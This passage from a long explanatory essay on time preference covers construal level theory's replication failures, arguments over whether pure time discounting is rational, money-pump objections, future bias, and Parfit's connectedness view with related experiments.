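The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman proposed that people think about distant events in terms of why they would do them, and about near events in terms of what doing them involves. Someone invited to give a talk in five years might see it as a chance to share their research, then spend the day before thinking about the early train and their unfinished slides. Since the practical demands are mostly drawbacks, people who overlook them when an event is far off will agree to it too readily. This idea is part of construal level theory, which makes similar claims about events that are physically far away, unlikely, or happening to people unlike oneself.

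In a 1998 experiment, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 everyday activities either tomorrow or next year. For each activity, people chose between two descriptions, such as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house" for locking a door. Those who imagined next year chose more of the descriptions that gave a purpose. The difference was large, at 0.92 standard deviations. If the counts follow a bell curve, a random person from the "next year" group would choose more purpose descriptions than a random person from the "tomorrow" group 74 per cent of the time.

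Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, repeated the experiment with 2,941 people, as part of a project in 78 laboratories. On average, people chose 9.41 descriptions by purpose for next year and 9.09 for tomorrow. The difference had shrunk to 0.08 standard deviations, and the 74 per cent had fallen to 52 per cent. An experiment needs about 4,900 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect this small, but half of the earlier experiments had 70 or fewer.

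*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a reply in defence of the theory, attributes the small result to inattentive participants, poor translations and weak instructions. It also reports that a new analysis of some of the data and a new experiment both show an effect of distance in time. Inattention probably does not explain the small result, because the estimate was still 0.08 after Calderon and colleagues removed everyone who could not remember which date they had imagined. Translation remains a possible cause. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories* also raises concerns about the design and the measure.

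The project used a single questionnaire and tested only how people describe actions, not what they choose to do. But the theory has also done badly in other tests. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 randomly selected studies with samples two and a half times as large, and 19 failed to replicate. People may well overlook the practical side of a distant commitment, but there is now little evidence that distance in time makes them do so enough to affect their decisions.

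### Telling these mistakes from present bias

The table shows how a person would answer in each case and a further question that would help distinguish the mistake from present bias.

| Cause | Accept now? | Accept in five years? | Accept when the five years are up? | Further question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | No | Yes | No | None |
| Expecting too much spare time | No | Yes | No | Would you accept if your weeks in five years were as full as this one? |
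| Projecting a calm state | No | Yes | No | Do you still accept the distant date when you are asked in a nervous moment? |
| Overlooking practical details | No | Yes | No | Do you still accept after writing down what the first week would involve? |
| Failing to foresee new tastes or values | Yes | Yes | No | When you refuse, would you agree to start five years later? |

A present-biased person would answer yes to the question about full weeks, because the effort and the benefit of the course would both still be years away. Someone who had counted on free evenings would answer no. Writing down the details might also change that person's mind by reminding them how many evenings the course takes up.

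Detecting a projected state requires asking the person the same question in different moods. Just before going on stage, the nervous speaker predicts that a talk in five years will cause the full 20 units of distress, and refuses it. When calm, they accept it. Present bias would not explain the change, because the talk is five years away both times. Waiting before agreeing similarly lets a person reconsider in a different mood. Gülüm Taş and colleagues report that 9 per cent of couples who had applied for divorce in Korea changed their minds after a compulsory waiting period, but they think that such periods need testing for other kinds of decision.

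The five-year test can't detect a future change in tastes or values, because the person accepts both places. Before committing, they can ask how many of the plans they made five years ago they would still choose, or talk to people who took the course at 35. If they refuse in 2035, asking whether they would accept a later start helps show why. A present-biased person would still happily sign up for 2040, but someone who no longer cares about the career would not, because the course is worth −4 to them at any date.

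Several causes can also operate at once, and comparing the benefits a person would require helps separate their effects. Suppose a busy person has a β of 0.7 and wrongly expects the cost of a task to fall from 15 to 10 units in five years. They would need a benefit of 21.4 units to start now, but only 10 to plan to start in five years. If they expected to be as busy then as they are today, they would need 15. The mistaken forecast therefore accounts for 5 units of the 11.4-unit gap, and present bias accounts for the other 6.4.

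## Whether it is rational to care less about later parts of one's life

A person who wrongly expects to have free evenings in five years has made a mistake that better information would correct. But someone may know exactly how tiring a year of retraining will be and how much they will enjoy the better job that follows, and still give the job less weight only because it comes later. This is called pure time preference, and it is harder to criticise than a mistaken expectation. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether it is a failure of reason or a fact about what the person wants.

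### Neutrality, a constant rate, or no rule at all

In *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene imagines someone who prefers one cookie now to two tomorrow, but prefers two cookies in eight days to one in seven. This person admits to wanting the early cookie mainly because it comes sooner.

Time neutralists, including Greene, object to choosing one cookie now. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that his feelings next year should matter to him as much as his feelings in the next minute, if he could be equally sure of them. John Rawls agreed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but allowed people to consider risk and changes in their capacity for enjoyment. Neutralists think the right discount rate for utility is zero, so they value the retraining course at +2 whenever it starts.

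Most economists do not object to someone preferring one cookie today to two tomorrow, unless that person also prefers two cookies in eight days to one in seven. If a day's wait outweighs a second cookie now, it should also outweigh one next week. On this view, a person may discount the future at 3 per cent or at 30, as long as the rate is constant.

Permissivists find nothing irrational in either answer, or in giving both. The person gives up some pleasure to have the rest sooner, and may later wish they had chosen differently, but they do not contradict themselves at any one time. Callender argues in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* that it is often rational to discount at a non-constant rate. Dale Dorsey defends caring more about the near future by comparing it with caring more about one's family.

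### Why a mere date should matter

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a man called Proximus, who cares more about what is near in time even though he is thinking clearly. Suppose that Proximus discounts at a constant 20 per cent a year. He turns down the retraining course, which is worth −0.40 to him, although he knows that it would take 10 units from him now and give him 12 later. The economist Arthur Pigou blamed such choices on a defective "telescopic faculty", which makes later pleasures look smaller than they are. But Proximus sees the later pleasure at its full size, so if he is irrational, the fault must lie in how much weight he gives it.

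Neutralists reply that Proximus has no reason for those weights. The philosopher Meghan Sullivan holds that a prudent person's preferences should not respond to arbitrary differences. Podgorski explains that a difference is arbitrary if it gives no reason to prefer one thing to another. People who prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla have a reason, because they enjoy chocolate more. Proximus has no such reason, since he would enjoy the better job just as much next year as this year.

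Followers of the Scottish philosopher David Hume deny that basic preferences need reasons. In their view, reason can expose false beliefs or contradictory preferences, but it cannot determine what anyone should want. Sullivan considers her principle an elementary demand for consistency, but Podgorski thinks it requires more than that. Someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples is inconsistent, but someone who simply prefers apples to oranges and can't say why is not.

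Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson take the less radical view that some grounds for a preference count neither for nor against it, and that people may act on them. Callender gives the example of opera tickets that are equally good this month and next. It seems harmless to go this month simply because it is sooner. But the example supports using time only to break a tie, and Proximus lets time outweigh a gain of 2 units.

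The Humean view also has a drawback, because it implies that Garfield, who minds pain more on Mondays than on other days, is not irrational. Anyone who thinks Garfield is irrational but Proximus is reasonable has to explain why distance from the present is a better basis for concern than the day of the week.

Dorsey offers such an explanation. Most people think it permissible to favor their friends and relatives over strangers, and he argues that we have similar bonds with our nearer selves. Podgorski doubts that the usual grounds for favoring other people apply here. We may owe our parents something for raising us, but our self next year has done no more for us than our self in thirty years. We share experiences with friends, but we have shared none with either future self. Dorsey could answer that we simply do care more about the nearer self, but if caring more about someone were enough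 to justify favoring them, it could also justify favoring people with green eyes. One could also defend Proximus by saying that his later self will be less connected to him, but this would justify discounting for lost connectedness, not for time itself.

Greene also objects that people like Proximus prefer a life that is worse by their own standards. Proximus would agree that the course adds 2 units to his life, but he does not rank lives by their totals. A neutralist must assume that rational people always prefer what is best for them overall to show that he should. Podgorski thinks this assumption is too strong because it would make it irrational to sacrifice some of one's own good for other people or for art. If people can rationally care about such things, they can also rationally care about when things happen, unless that concern is arbitrary. The objection therefore adds little to the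 argument about reasons.

### Paying to enrol and paying to withdraw

Economists who accept a constant rate of 3 per cent cannot object that discounting is arbitrary, because the objection would apply to their own rate too. Their main argument against hyperbolic discounting is that people whose preferences reverse will pay fees and get nothing in return. Here is how that happens to the hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.25, with the fees measured in units of utility.

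1. In 2030 the person values a place on the 2035 course at +0.36, so they pay up to 0.35 to enrol.
2. In 2035 the course is about to begin and is worth −0.40, so they pay up to 0.40 to withdraw.
3. They have no place, just as before they enrolled, but they have paid twice.

Judging from either 2030 or 2035, the person would rather have made neither trade. By their 2030 weights, the two fees together leave them 0.53 worse off. In 2035 the enrolment fee is in the past, but they are still 0.40 worse off than if they had never enrolled. Someone who discounts at a constant 3 per cent would still value the course at +1.64 in 2035 and would not pay to leave.

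A person who foresees this can decline the first trade. They know in 2030 that they would later pay to withdraw, so they refuse the place even if it is free. The trader can profit only from a naive customer, whose mistake is a false belief about their own later choices.

However, the conflict still causes a loss when the person foresees it. The sophisticated person avoids both fees but misses a course that, in 2030, they value at +0.36. They would pay up to that amount for a contract that prevented them from withdrawing. The person with a constant rate does not need such a contract.

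A broker can even make money from the person's foresight. Suppose the person already has a place on the course, and the broker plans to offer them a way out in 2035 for 0.30. They know they would accept, and by their present weights that fee costs 0.13. Without the offer they would attend, which is worth +0.36 to them today. They will therefore gladly pay the broker 0.20 now for a promise not to make the offer. They then attend the course, which they could have done for nothing by turning the offer down.

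Whether this makes them irrational depends on whether we judge each decision separately or the whole series. As Podgorski reports, the philosophers Isaac Levi and Brian Hedden object that the person never controls both trades at once. A person who did would enrol and stay enrolled. In 2030 they can only predict what they will do in 2035, and given that prediction, paying the broker is their best option. Hedden holds more generally that whether a person is rational at a given moment depends only on their state of mind at that moment, so a conflict between their preferences on two dates does not make them irrational on either.

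Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, objects that a set of preferences can avoid one bad series of trades without being better overall. Someone who does not discount would never pay both fees, but they would also refuse the earlier loan of 10 units now, with 12 repaid a year later, which the hyperbolic person values at +0.40. If that loan is the only offer the hyperbolic person ever receives, giving up discounting would leave them worse off by their present standards.

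The argument also applies to people who seem rational. Suppose someone who discounts at 3 per cent pays up to 1.41 units to enrol, then stops caring about the career. The course is now worth −4 units to them, so they will pay up to 4 to withdraw. A trader could profit from this change in values, but few people would call the change irrational for that reason.

The argument also does not apply to everyone whose discount rate falls with delay. The person with an illness of unknown severity has the same weights in 2030 as the hyperbolic person, but values the course at +0.80 in 2035 and would not pay to leave. To show that falling rates are themselves irrational, economists must also assume that a rational person is time invariant, meaning that they discount in the same way at every date. Arif Ahmed defends this assumption by asking why the length of time someone has already lived should affect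 how much they care about their future. Podgorski answers that a change can be permissible even if nothing requires it. Greene asks why one person must always use the same rate if different people may rationally use different ones.

Podgorski suggests a version of the argument without this assumption. A person who discounts hyperbolically today might be committed to endorsing the same attitude in the future, and it may be irrational to endorse attitudes that together would lead them to pay for nothing. The person would then already be irrational in 2030, before any reversal. People whose values change would not be irrational in this way, because they never endorse both sets of values. Podgorski admits that it is unclear what "endorsing" means here. It cannot mean wanting to have the attitude later, because in 2030 the hyperbolic person would like their 2035 self to give 2036 a relative weight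 of 0.9, not the 0.8 it will give.

### Callender's case for other patterns

Callender sets out what he considers the best argument for a constant discount rate, then rejects it. On this argument, preferences should be time invariant because it is arbitrary to care about particular dates, and time consistent because inconsistency would let others exploit us, which is self-defeating. Time invariance and time consistency together imply stationarity, which implies a constant rate under the usual further conditions.

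He doubts that the risk of exploitation justifies such a strong conclusion. Only someone who knew when a person would change their mind, and at what price, could exploit the change, and we rarely meet such people. He also thinks that time consistency is too strict a requirement for anyone whose tastes and knowledge change. If someone bought a bright orange car because they had wanted one ten years earlier, we would find them strange and not especially rational.

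Callender suspects that critics of hyperbolic discounting often dislike impatience and mistake this for a dislike of the hyperbolic curve. But even very heavy discounting at a constant rate never makes anyone break a plan. A hyperbolic discounter with a k of 0.001 gives an outcome fifty years away a weight of 0.95, and will change their mind only when two options are almost equally good. Callender thinks much of hyperbolic discounters' bad reputation comes from a well-known experiment in which children could have a larger treat if they waited for the experimenter to return. He objects that the experiment did not test discounting, because nobody told the children how long they would have to wait. Taking the smaller treat may have been sensible for some of them.

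He also argues that steep, falling discount rates may suit people who cannot count on food, safety or a long life. Sozou's calculation about unknown hazards supports this. If hardship makes people discount steeply, treating their discounting as the cause of their poverty reverses cause and effect.

A defender of the constant rate can reply that none of this is pure time preference. Hungry people who take the early meal may be allowing for risk, and the rule applies only to the discounting that remains after that. Callender doubts that we can separate that remainder. People age and get closer to death, which gives them good reasons to value things differently at different dates. To remove the influence of ageing and mortality, we would have to imagine people who do not age or know that they will die, and he sees little reason for us to follow rules that suit such people.

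Miller, Norton and Latham argue in *Pure and Impure Time Preferences* that people need memories and other records of how actions led to results in order to make decisions. Such records exist only where entropy (roughly, physical disorder) increases over time, and people age wherever it does. If so, the laws of nature prevent any decision-maker from having time preferences that ageing does not affect.

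Greene replies that the neutralists' case does not depend on anyone having a preference based on time alone. Suppose someone chooses a fish and chip shop partly because it is cheap and partly because it is likely to give them food poisoning. The food poisoning is a bad reason even though they also have a good one, and it would be bad even if nobody ever chose a shop for that reason alone. In the earlier example of a promised pound, risk and wealth accounted for most of the 4.9 per cent discount and pure time preference for only about a fifth. A neutralist can object to that fifth without objecting to the rest.

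*Arbitrariness Arguments against Temporal Discounting* (Smartt, 2021) adds that people can give a relevant consideration too much weight. Someone who takes a donut today because waiting is unpleasant has a reason, but their preference is still arbitrary if they exaggerate how unpleasant the wait will be. Smartt also argues that a rule can apply to a preference even if the preference is hard to detect. With enough ingenuity, we can redescribe almost any preference as a response to something other than time, but the description may be false.

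These replies defend neutrality as a principle, but they do not show that people violate it. Callender points out that experimenters would have to control for everything that changes with time to prove that someone discounts for time itself, and Greene concedes that nobody has done so.

Greene also objects to Callender's use of neutralist philosophers to defend a constant discount rate, because an argument against giving any weight to time cannot justify a constant rate of 3 per cent. In Greene's view, economists disliked discounting but had given up judging what people want, so they criticised it only where it made people inconsistent. Greene thinks people should be neutralists if they are willing to criticise preferences themselves and permissivists if they are not.

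Greene's choice leaves little reason to require a constant positive discount rate in general, but such a rate can still be useful for a particular plan. Callender accepts that a constant rate makes sense for someone setting an alarm for work, because eight hours will hardly change their age, values or need for an income, though five years may change all three.

### Deriving a constant rate from neutrality

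A preference may depend on how far an outcome is from the present, as Proximus's does, or on its calendar date, as Garfield's does. In a later paper, *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, Callender (2023) calls ignoring an outcome's distance from the present "tensed" neutrality and ignoring its calendar date "tenseless" neutrality. He derives a constant discount rate from neutrality in three steps.

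1. If distance from the present does not matter, moving only the evaluation date cannot change how a person ranks two outcomes. This is time consistency.
2. If calendar dates do not matter, moving the evaluation date and both outcomes together cannot change the ranking. This is time invariance.
3. By Halevy's result, these two properties imply stationarity, which leads to a constant rate under Fishburn and Rubinstein's other conditions.

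Callender explains how someone could resist each premise. Tastes change, so a person who once preferred chocolate ice cream to coffee and now prefers coffee has done nothing wrong. Calendar dates also matter, because of birthdays, wars and financial crises. He thinks the best response to this is Katie Steele's suggestion to count such effects as part of an outcome's utility, so that champagne is worth more on a birthday. Distance from the present is harder to treat this way, because it changes while the champagne and the birthday stay the same. Callender finds it hard to see why that change alone should alter anyone's preferences.

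The derivation is valid, but it uses only part of what neutralists believe. In 2030 the person who discounts at 3 per cent gives 2035 a weight of 0.859, and in 2035 they give it a weight of 1. Distance from the present matters to them, although it never changes how they rank two outcomes. They are consistent and time invariant but not neutral. Callender acknowledges that deriving a rate of zero would require a stricter principle, under which the timing of an outcome makes no difference. Podgorski raises the opposite difficulty, that people who defend discounting will not accept neutrality as a premise.

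### Pains that are over

People also care whether an experience is past or future. Podgorski adapts a case of Parfit's in which a patient, Dolores, wakes in hospital on a Tuesday. Either she had two hours of painful surgery on Monday and has forgotten it, or she will have one hour of it on Wednesday. Most people would expect her to hope the surgery was on Monday, even though her life would then contain more pain. Philosophers call this preference future bias, and a preference like Proximus's near bias.

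Surveys confirm that future bias is common. *Against a normative asymmetry between near- and future-bias* (Latham, Miller and Norton, 2023) cites a study in which a clear majority would rather have had ten bad experiences in the past than one in the future. Near bias is less uniform. Miller and colleagues report that people on average preferred good events to be near and bad ones to be distant, but that large groups had no preference or the opposite one.

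In *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases* (2023), Latham and colleagues asked people to imagine a pill that would cause three days of intense pain, pleasure or some other strong experience. When the experience was unpleasant, more people wanted it tomorrow than in five months. They may have wanted to avoid months of dread, which would not be a pure time preference. Still, the result gives us reason not to assume that everyone wants to put off unpleasant experiences.

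Many philosophers consider near bias irrational and future bias reasonable. The argument about arbitrariness makes this combination hard to defend, because if an experience's timing gives Proximus no reason to care less about it, it is unclear why it should give Dolores one. Some answer that we can affect the future but not the past. Podgorski replies that we want pleasures to be in the future whether or not we can control them. Others appeal to the flow of time, which carries us away from past pains and towards future ones. Podgorski grants that time may flow, but finds no good explanation of why that should make a future pain matter more.

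The constant-rate view also has a problem with the past. Callender notes, following Hedden, that extending a constant rate backwards makes distant past events matter more than recent ones. At 3 per cent a year, a pleasure from fifty years ago would count about 4.6 times as much as the same pleasure today. Economists usually avoid this by applying the rate only to the future, but then they need a separate explanation of why people care so little about the past.

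Latham, Miller and Norton argue that near bias and future bias are at least partly due to the same causes, which makes it less plausible that only one of them is rational. Their evidence is not yet secure, because *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases* did not confirm the moderate link they had previously found between the two biases. An apparent link in the new data disappeared when the researchers left out people who had no preference on one of the questions. Even if the biases share a cause, only one of them might be rational, because two attitudes can have the same cause and different justifications.

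Podgorski takes a similar exploitation argument about future bias from the philosopher Tom Dougherty. Suppose that Dolores dislikes risk and does not know whether she will have the Monday operation or the Wednesday one. On Sunday she takes an unpleasant pill that shortens the Monday operation by ten minutes and lengthens the Wednesday one by ten, because this narrows the gap between the worst case and the best. On Tuesday, still not knowing which operation she has, she cares only about pain to come. She takes another unpleasant pill, which shortens the Wednesday operation by ten minutes but causes ten minutes of pain on Wednesday if she has already had the Monday one. Whichever operation she has, her total pain from surgery and side effects is the same as if she had taken neither pill, so she has taken two unpleasant pills for no benefit. As with the retraining fees, though, she never controls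 both decisions at once.

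## Whether a weaker connection to the later self justifies discounting

Proximus's only reason for caring less about a later benefit is that it is later. Someone else might care less about a benefit thirty years away because their later self will remember little of their present life and may not share their present aims. Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that this second attitude can be reasonable even if Proximus's is not.

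### Direct links and overlapping chains

The argument depends on two relations between a person at one time and the same person at another. The first, connectedness, consists of direct psychological links, such as remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having the same belief, desire or character trait. It comes in degrees, because there may be thousands of these links or only one. Parfit calls it strong when there are at least half as many links as hold over a single day in nearly everyone's life.

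Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. A woman of 70 may remember almost nothing of being 20 and have different friends, beliefs and ambitions, so she is only weakly connected to her younger self. But on every day in between, she was strongly connected to herself on the day before, so she is fully continuous with the 20-year-old. On Parfit's view, this continuity makes her the same person, at least if nobody else is continuous with the 20-year-old.

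### The steps of the argument

1. Being the same person over time consists only of physical and psychological links. There is no further fact, such as having the same soul.
2. What gives people reason for special concern about their own future is therefore connectedness and continuity.
3. Connectedness matters in its own right, and not only as part of the chain.
4. Connectedness is nearly always weaker over longer periods.
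5. It is not irrational to care less when one of the reasons for caring is weaker.

A person can therefore reasonably care less about the distant parts of their life. The conclusion permits this discounting but does not require it.

A neutralist might object that every part of a person's future is equally theirs. Parfit replies that this is true but trivial. All our relatives are equally our relatives, but nobody thinks that very distant cousins should therefore inherit as much as children.

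Some philosophers object to the second step because they think that, without a further fact, people would have no special reason to care about their own future at all. Parfit thinks we can defend this view but don't have to accept it.

To support the third step, he imagines learning that in two days he will have lost every memory of his life up to now. Tomorrow's memories would keep the chain intact, but most people would still deeply regret the loss. The example shows that people want to keep their memories, but it is less clear that a day of pain would matter less to them if it came after those memories had gone. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit himself says it is controversial to claim that people can ignore future pain if no memories will link it to the rest of their lives.

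Someone could also accept the first four steps but deny that ordinary lives ever lose enough connectedness to justify caring less. Parfit once answered that anything important matters less when there is less of it, but he withdrew this answer because it assumes what it is meant to prove. He relied instead on comparing a day of pain tomorrow with a day of pain in forty years, when much of the connection will be gone. Neutralists can reply that the second day would hurt just as much, and here the two sides simply disagree.

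Losing connections is not always a reason for regret. Parfit imagines that hypnosis removes his laziness, his fear of flying and all his memories of a wretched life. He would be much less connected to the person who woke up, but he thinks the improvement would more than make up for this. Someone who takes the retraining course to become more confident might likewise care more about their changed self.

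### Discounting for lost connection instead of time

This kind of discounting depends on how much a person changes, and delay matters only because change takes time. Suppose two people both expect a benefit in ten years, but one expects a religious conversion before then and the other expects to stay much the same. The argument allows the first to discount the benefit more.

Discounting based on weaker connection would follow a different pattern from present bias. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit describes resolving to rip a plaster off his leg in five minutes, then preferring to ease it off when the moment comes. Nobody's character changes much in five minutes, so lost connection can't explain the reversal. He expects connectedness to fall little within a month, perhaps not much within a year, and a great deal within forty years. The discount rate could therefore be low at first and higher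 later, or rise sharply during a year of upheaval.

An upheaval with a fixed date, like other weights tied to the calendar, need not make a person's later preferences conflict with their earlier plans. If a conversion in 2036 will break half of a person's remaining links, it halves the weight of 2037 relative to 2035, whether they decide in 2030 or in 2035. The conflict comes from gradual losses that are measured afresh from each new present.

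### Ahmed's objection

In *Rationality and Future Discounting*, Ahmed (2018) argues that gradual loss of connection leads to discounting that others can exploit. He assumes that each link has a constant chance of breaking in any short period, but that some kinds of link last longer than others. The memory of an ordinary commute soon fades, while a trait such as shyness may last for decades. In his simplest version, the weight given to a later date is the share of today's links that will still exist then.

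As an invented example, let everyday memories make up half of the links and lasting traits the other half. Each year 60 per cent of the remaining memories survive, and 95 per cent of the traits. The share of links left is 77.5 per cent after one year, 42.6 per cent after five and 39.1 per cent after six. The retraining course is then worth

−10 + 0.775 × 12 = −0.70

if it starts now, and

−10 × 0.426 + 12 × 0.391 = +0.43

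if it starts in five years.

The discount rate falls because the short-lived links disappear first. After five years, memories make up only about 9 per cent of the links that remain, so the yearly loss has dropped from 22.5 per cent to about 8. Ahmed compares this to a lump of fast-decaying polonium and slow-decaying uranium. The rate falls for the same mathematical reason in Sozou's average over unknown hazards, but there a person who survives learns that the hazard is probably low. Here the 2035 self has new everyday memories, which will fade as quickly as the old ones did. If the person counts the links again in 2035, the course is worth −0.70 and they refuse it.

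Reversals like this expose people to bad trades. In Ahmed's deliberately extreme example, Alice ends up worse off on every day affected. She expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she values a unit on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday, but on Tuesday she values it at only 0.2.

1. On Monday she gives up 20 units on Wednesday for 30 on Thursday, which count as 24. She now expects 40 and 90.
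2. On Tuesday she gives up 40 units on Thursday, which count as 8, for 10 on Wednesday. She now expects 50 and 50.

Foreseeing the second trade does not prevent her loss. If she refused the first trade, she would still accept the second on Tuesday and end up with 70 units and 20, which is worth 86 by Monday's weights. Making both trades leaves her with 50 and 50, which is worth 90 by the same weights, so she knowingly makes both.

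Adding continuity does not solve the problem. If half of the total weight goes to continuity, which stays complete throughout a life, and half to connectedness, the person in the invented example would accept the course at both dates. But their discount rate would still fall, from about 11 per cent in the first year to 2 per cent in the sixth, and the reversal would return if the course had a benefit of 11 instead of 12. Treating continuity as a condition for caring at all changes nothing, because it always holds within one life. Ahmed grants that weighting each date by the chance that the chain will still be unbroken could give a constant rate. But this allows only for the risk of not surviving, so it gives someone who is certain to survive no reason to discount.

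### What a defender could give up

The argument assumes time invariance, which Ahmed calls "stationarity", a word Halevy uses for a different condition. Without that assumption, a person could become more patient with age at exactly the pace that keeps their plans stable. Ahmed objects that rationality should not demand more patience from people merely because they have lived longer, and that only connectedness and continuity were supposed to matter. A defender could answer that people may change less as they get older, and that this greater connectedness makes them more patient. But in the invented example, the 2035 self would have to expect to lose only 8 per cent of its links in the next year, although the 2030 self expected to lose 22.5 per cent. There is no reason why growing older should produce exactly that change.

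The other assumption is that the total number of links does not fall at a constant rate. If it did, so would the weights, and nobody could exploit them. Most people have no idea how quickly their memories and traits will disappear, so they might well assume a constant rate. Ahmed replies that a standard of rationality should also apply to people who know more, and that merely knowing that traits usually outlast everyday memories is enough to make someone's weights exploitable.

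A better defence is to question how much everyday memories count. If they had 5 per cent of the weight instead of half, the yearly loss would fall only from about 6.8 per cent in the first year to 5.2 per cent in the sixth. The retraining plan would then reverse only if its benefit were between about 10.5 and 10.7 units. Ahmed's proof still holds, since any difference in durability makes the rate fall, but it does not show that the effect is large. A defender can also deny that exploitable people are irrational, as Hedden and Callender do. The objection is therefore a strong argument against using lost connection to justify a constant rate, but a weaker argument against using it to justify any discounting at all.

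### Harming a later self as a moral wrong

If a later self is in some ways like another person, neglecting it may be morally wrong even if it is not irrational. Parfit considers a boy who starts smoking, knowing that it may cause him great suffering in fifty years. The boy hardly identifies with the man he will become, so he may not be irrational. But it is wrong to expose someone else to a painful death for a small pleasure, and Parfit concludes that the same is true of a future self. He compares future selves to future generations, who cannot defend their interests because they do not yet exist.

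He offers two explanations of why the boy acts wrongly. The boy increases the total amount of suffering, which is bad whoever suffers. Or he may have a special duty to his later self, as people have to their children or patients. In a discussion recorded in *Summary of discussion* (Dennett, 1982), the philosopher Daniel Dennett instead said that imprudence is wrong because imprudent people later burden society. That explanation would not cover someone whose later suffering burdens nobody else.

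The two explanations have different consequences for the retraining course. If only the total matters, refusing the course is wrong, because it spares the present self 10 units but deprives the later self of 12. But most people think we may decline to make a large sacrifice for someone else, even if they would gain slightly more than we would lose. Unless the person has a special duty to their later self, refusing to retrain looks more like declining to help than like causing harm. Smoking, or taking a loan that the later self must repay, is easier to condemn because it looks more like causing harm.

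### Do people who feel less connected discount more?

Shane Frederick's dissertation, *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity*, included a study meant to help estimate how much discounting this view of the self might justify. In the test Frederick published in 2003, people rated how similar they were to their past and future selves at intervals such as 5, 10 and 20 years, and said how much money at each future date would be as good as $100 tomorrow. People who felt more similar to their later selves were not noticeably more patient.

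In *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice* (2010), Bartels and Rips compared each student's answers across different periods. The 39 students discounted most steeply over the periods in which they expected connectedness to fall most, with a median correlation of −0.65 between the fall and the yearly discount factor. When Bartels and Rips instead compared different students at the same delay, as Frederick had, the correlations were mostly negligible.

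The first result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the periods had different lengths, and anything that changes quickly at first and slowly later would produce a similar correlation. In a follow-up with five equal periods of seven years, the median correlation shrank to −0.34. When people directly rated how connected their selves at the beginning and end of each period would be, it shrank to −0.11, which could easily be chance. Bartels and Rips suggest that people find it hard to compare two future selves.

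To separate change from delay, one experiment used descriptions of 20-year-old characters who would go through a great upheaval in 10, 20 or 30 years, such as a religious conversion or being kidnapped. Students chose between earlier and later payments on each character's behalf. Rated connectedness fell by 35 points out of 100 over a decade with an upheaval and by 8 over a decade without one. The students were less patient over decades with upheavals, scoring 2.86 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.18 over decades without them. The difference was smaller but persisted with events that should not affect a character's need for money or chance of being paid, such as learning that they were adopted.

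The effect on patience was modest. For the first decade, an upheaval lowered the average score by the equivalent of a roughly 1 percentage point increase in the annual discount rate. If the students had weighted later payments in proportion to connectedness, the increase would have been about 4 points. This comparison is rough because the scale was coarse and the students were choosing for someone else.

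### Experiments that change how connected people feel

Bartels and Urminsky (2011), in *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, tried to change people's sense of connection directly. A week or two before graduation, they had 141 students read either that graduating would transform their core identity or that their core identity would stay the same. The students then chose between a $120 gift certificate in a week and a larger one in a year, with a chance of receiving one of their choices. Those who read that they would change wanted an extra $67 on average to wait, and the others wanted $51.

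Bartels and Urminsky also tested whether the students who expected to change were less patient just because they were unsure what they would want in a year. In a second study of 118 young adults, some participants had to name the shop in advance, while others could choose it when the certificate became usable. Being able to choose later made people more patient in general, but expecting to change reduced patience about as much in both groups.

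Two other studies gave everyone the same information about identity. Participants judged how easily they could think of either two or ten reasons why their identity would stay stable. Ten seemed harder, which made people doubt their stability. In a study of 97 students, those asked about ten reasons rated their connectedness at 4.29 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.71 for those asked about two. They also planned to buy a laptop 1.8 months sooner, although its price was falling, and valued money due in a year at 48 per cent of its amount instead of 65 per cent. The change in discounting is large for such a small change in connectedness, so the task may also have affected something else.

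In the other study, of 71 adults, the task lowered the estimated long-term discount factor from 0.82 to 0.70 but had no clear effect on present bias. This fits Parfit's idea, since people should expect to change little by tomorrow. A final study measured connectedness in 57 students without manipulating it, then asked them about gift certificates three weeks later. Connectedness had a correlation of 0.29 with patience, so it accounted for about 8 per cent of the variance in patience. These samples are small, and none of the studies looked more than a year ahead.

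Caring about a later self may also make no difference unless people notice that they are choosing between present and future. In spending experiments reported in *To Know and To Care*, Urminsky and Frederick (2012) found that people who felt more connected to their later selves bought less when they were thinking about other uses for the money.

Bartels and Urminsky also describe two 2009 findings by Hal Ersner-Hershfield and colleagues. People discounted money less if their brain activity was similar when they thought about their present and future selves, and people with more assets felt more similar to the person they would be in ten years. Neither finding establishes cause. For example, owning a home and having savings could make people expect a more stable life, and so feel more similar to their future selves. Hershfield later used digitally aged portraits to encourage people to save.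 When the portraits work, they may do so by reminding people that they will be old rather than by making them feel that they will keep the same values.

### Choosing for a future self as for a stranger

Pronin, Olivola and Kennedy (2008) asked students how much of a disgusting liquid they would drink for science. As Bartels and Rips describe the experiment, some students chose for themselves that day, some for themselves the following semester, and some for the next participant. Students choosing for their future selves assigned about as much as those choosing for the next participant, while those choosing for themselves that day assigned less. Pronin and colleagues found the same pattern in decisions about tutoring other students during exam week, receiving e-mails for charity, and postponing a lottery prize to get a larger one.

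In a study by Pronin and colleagues, students agreed to drink more of a disgusting liquid next semester than right away, and they chose similar amounts for their future selves and for strangers. This resembles agreeing to something in five years that one would refuse today, but weak connectedness probably doesn't explain it, because a student keeps nearly all their values and traits until the next semester. Pronin and colleagues attribute the difference at least partly to feelings that influence only decisions about the present self. Someone about to drink the liquid can feel disgust, while someone choosing for next semester or for a stranger has to imagine it. People may therefore treat a future self like a stranger without believing that it will be one.

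### Five years and thirty-five years

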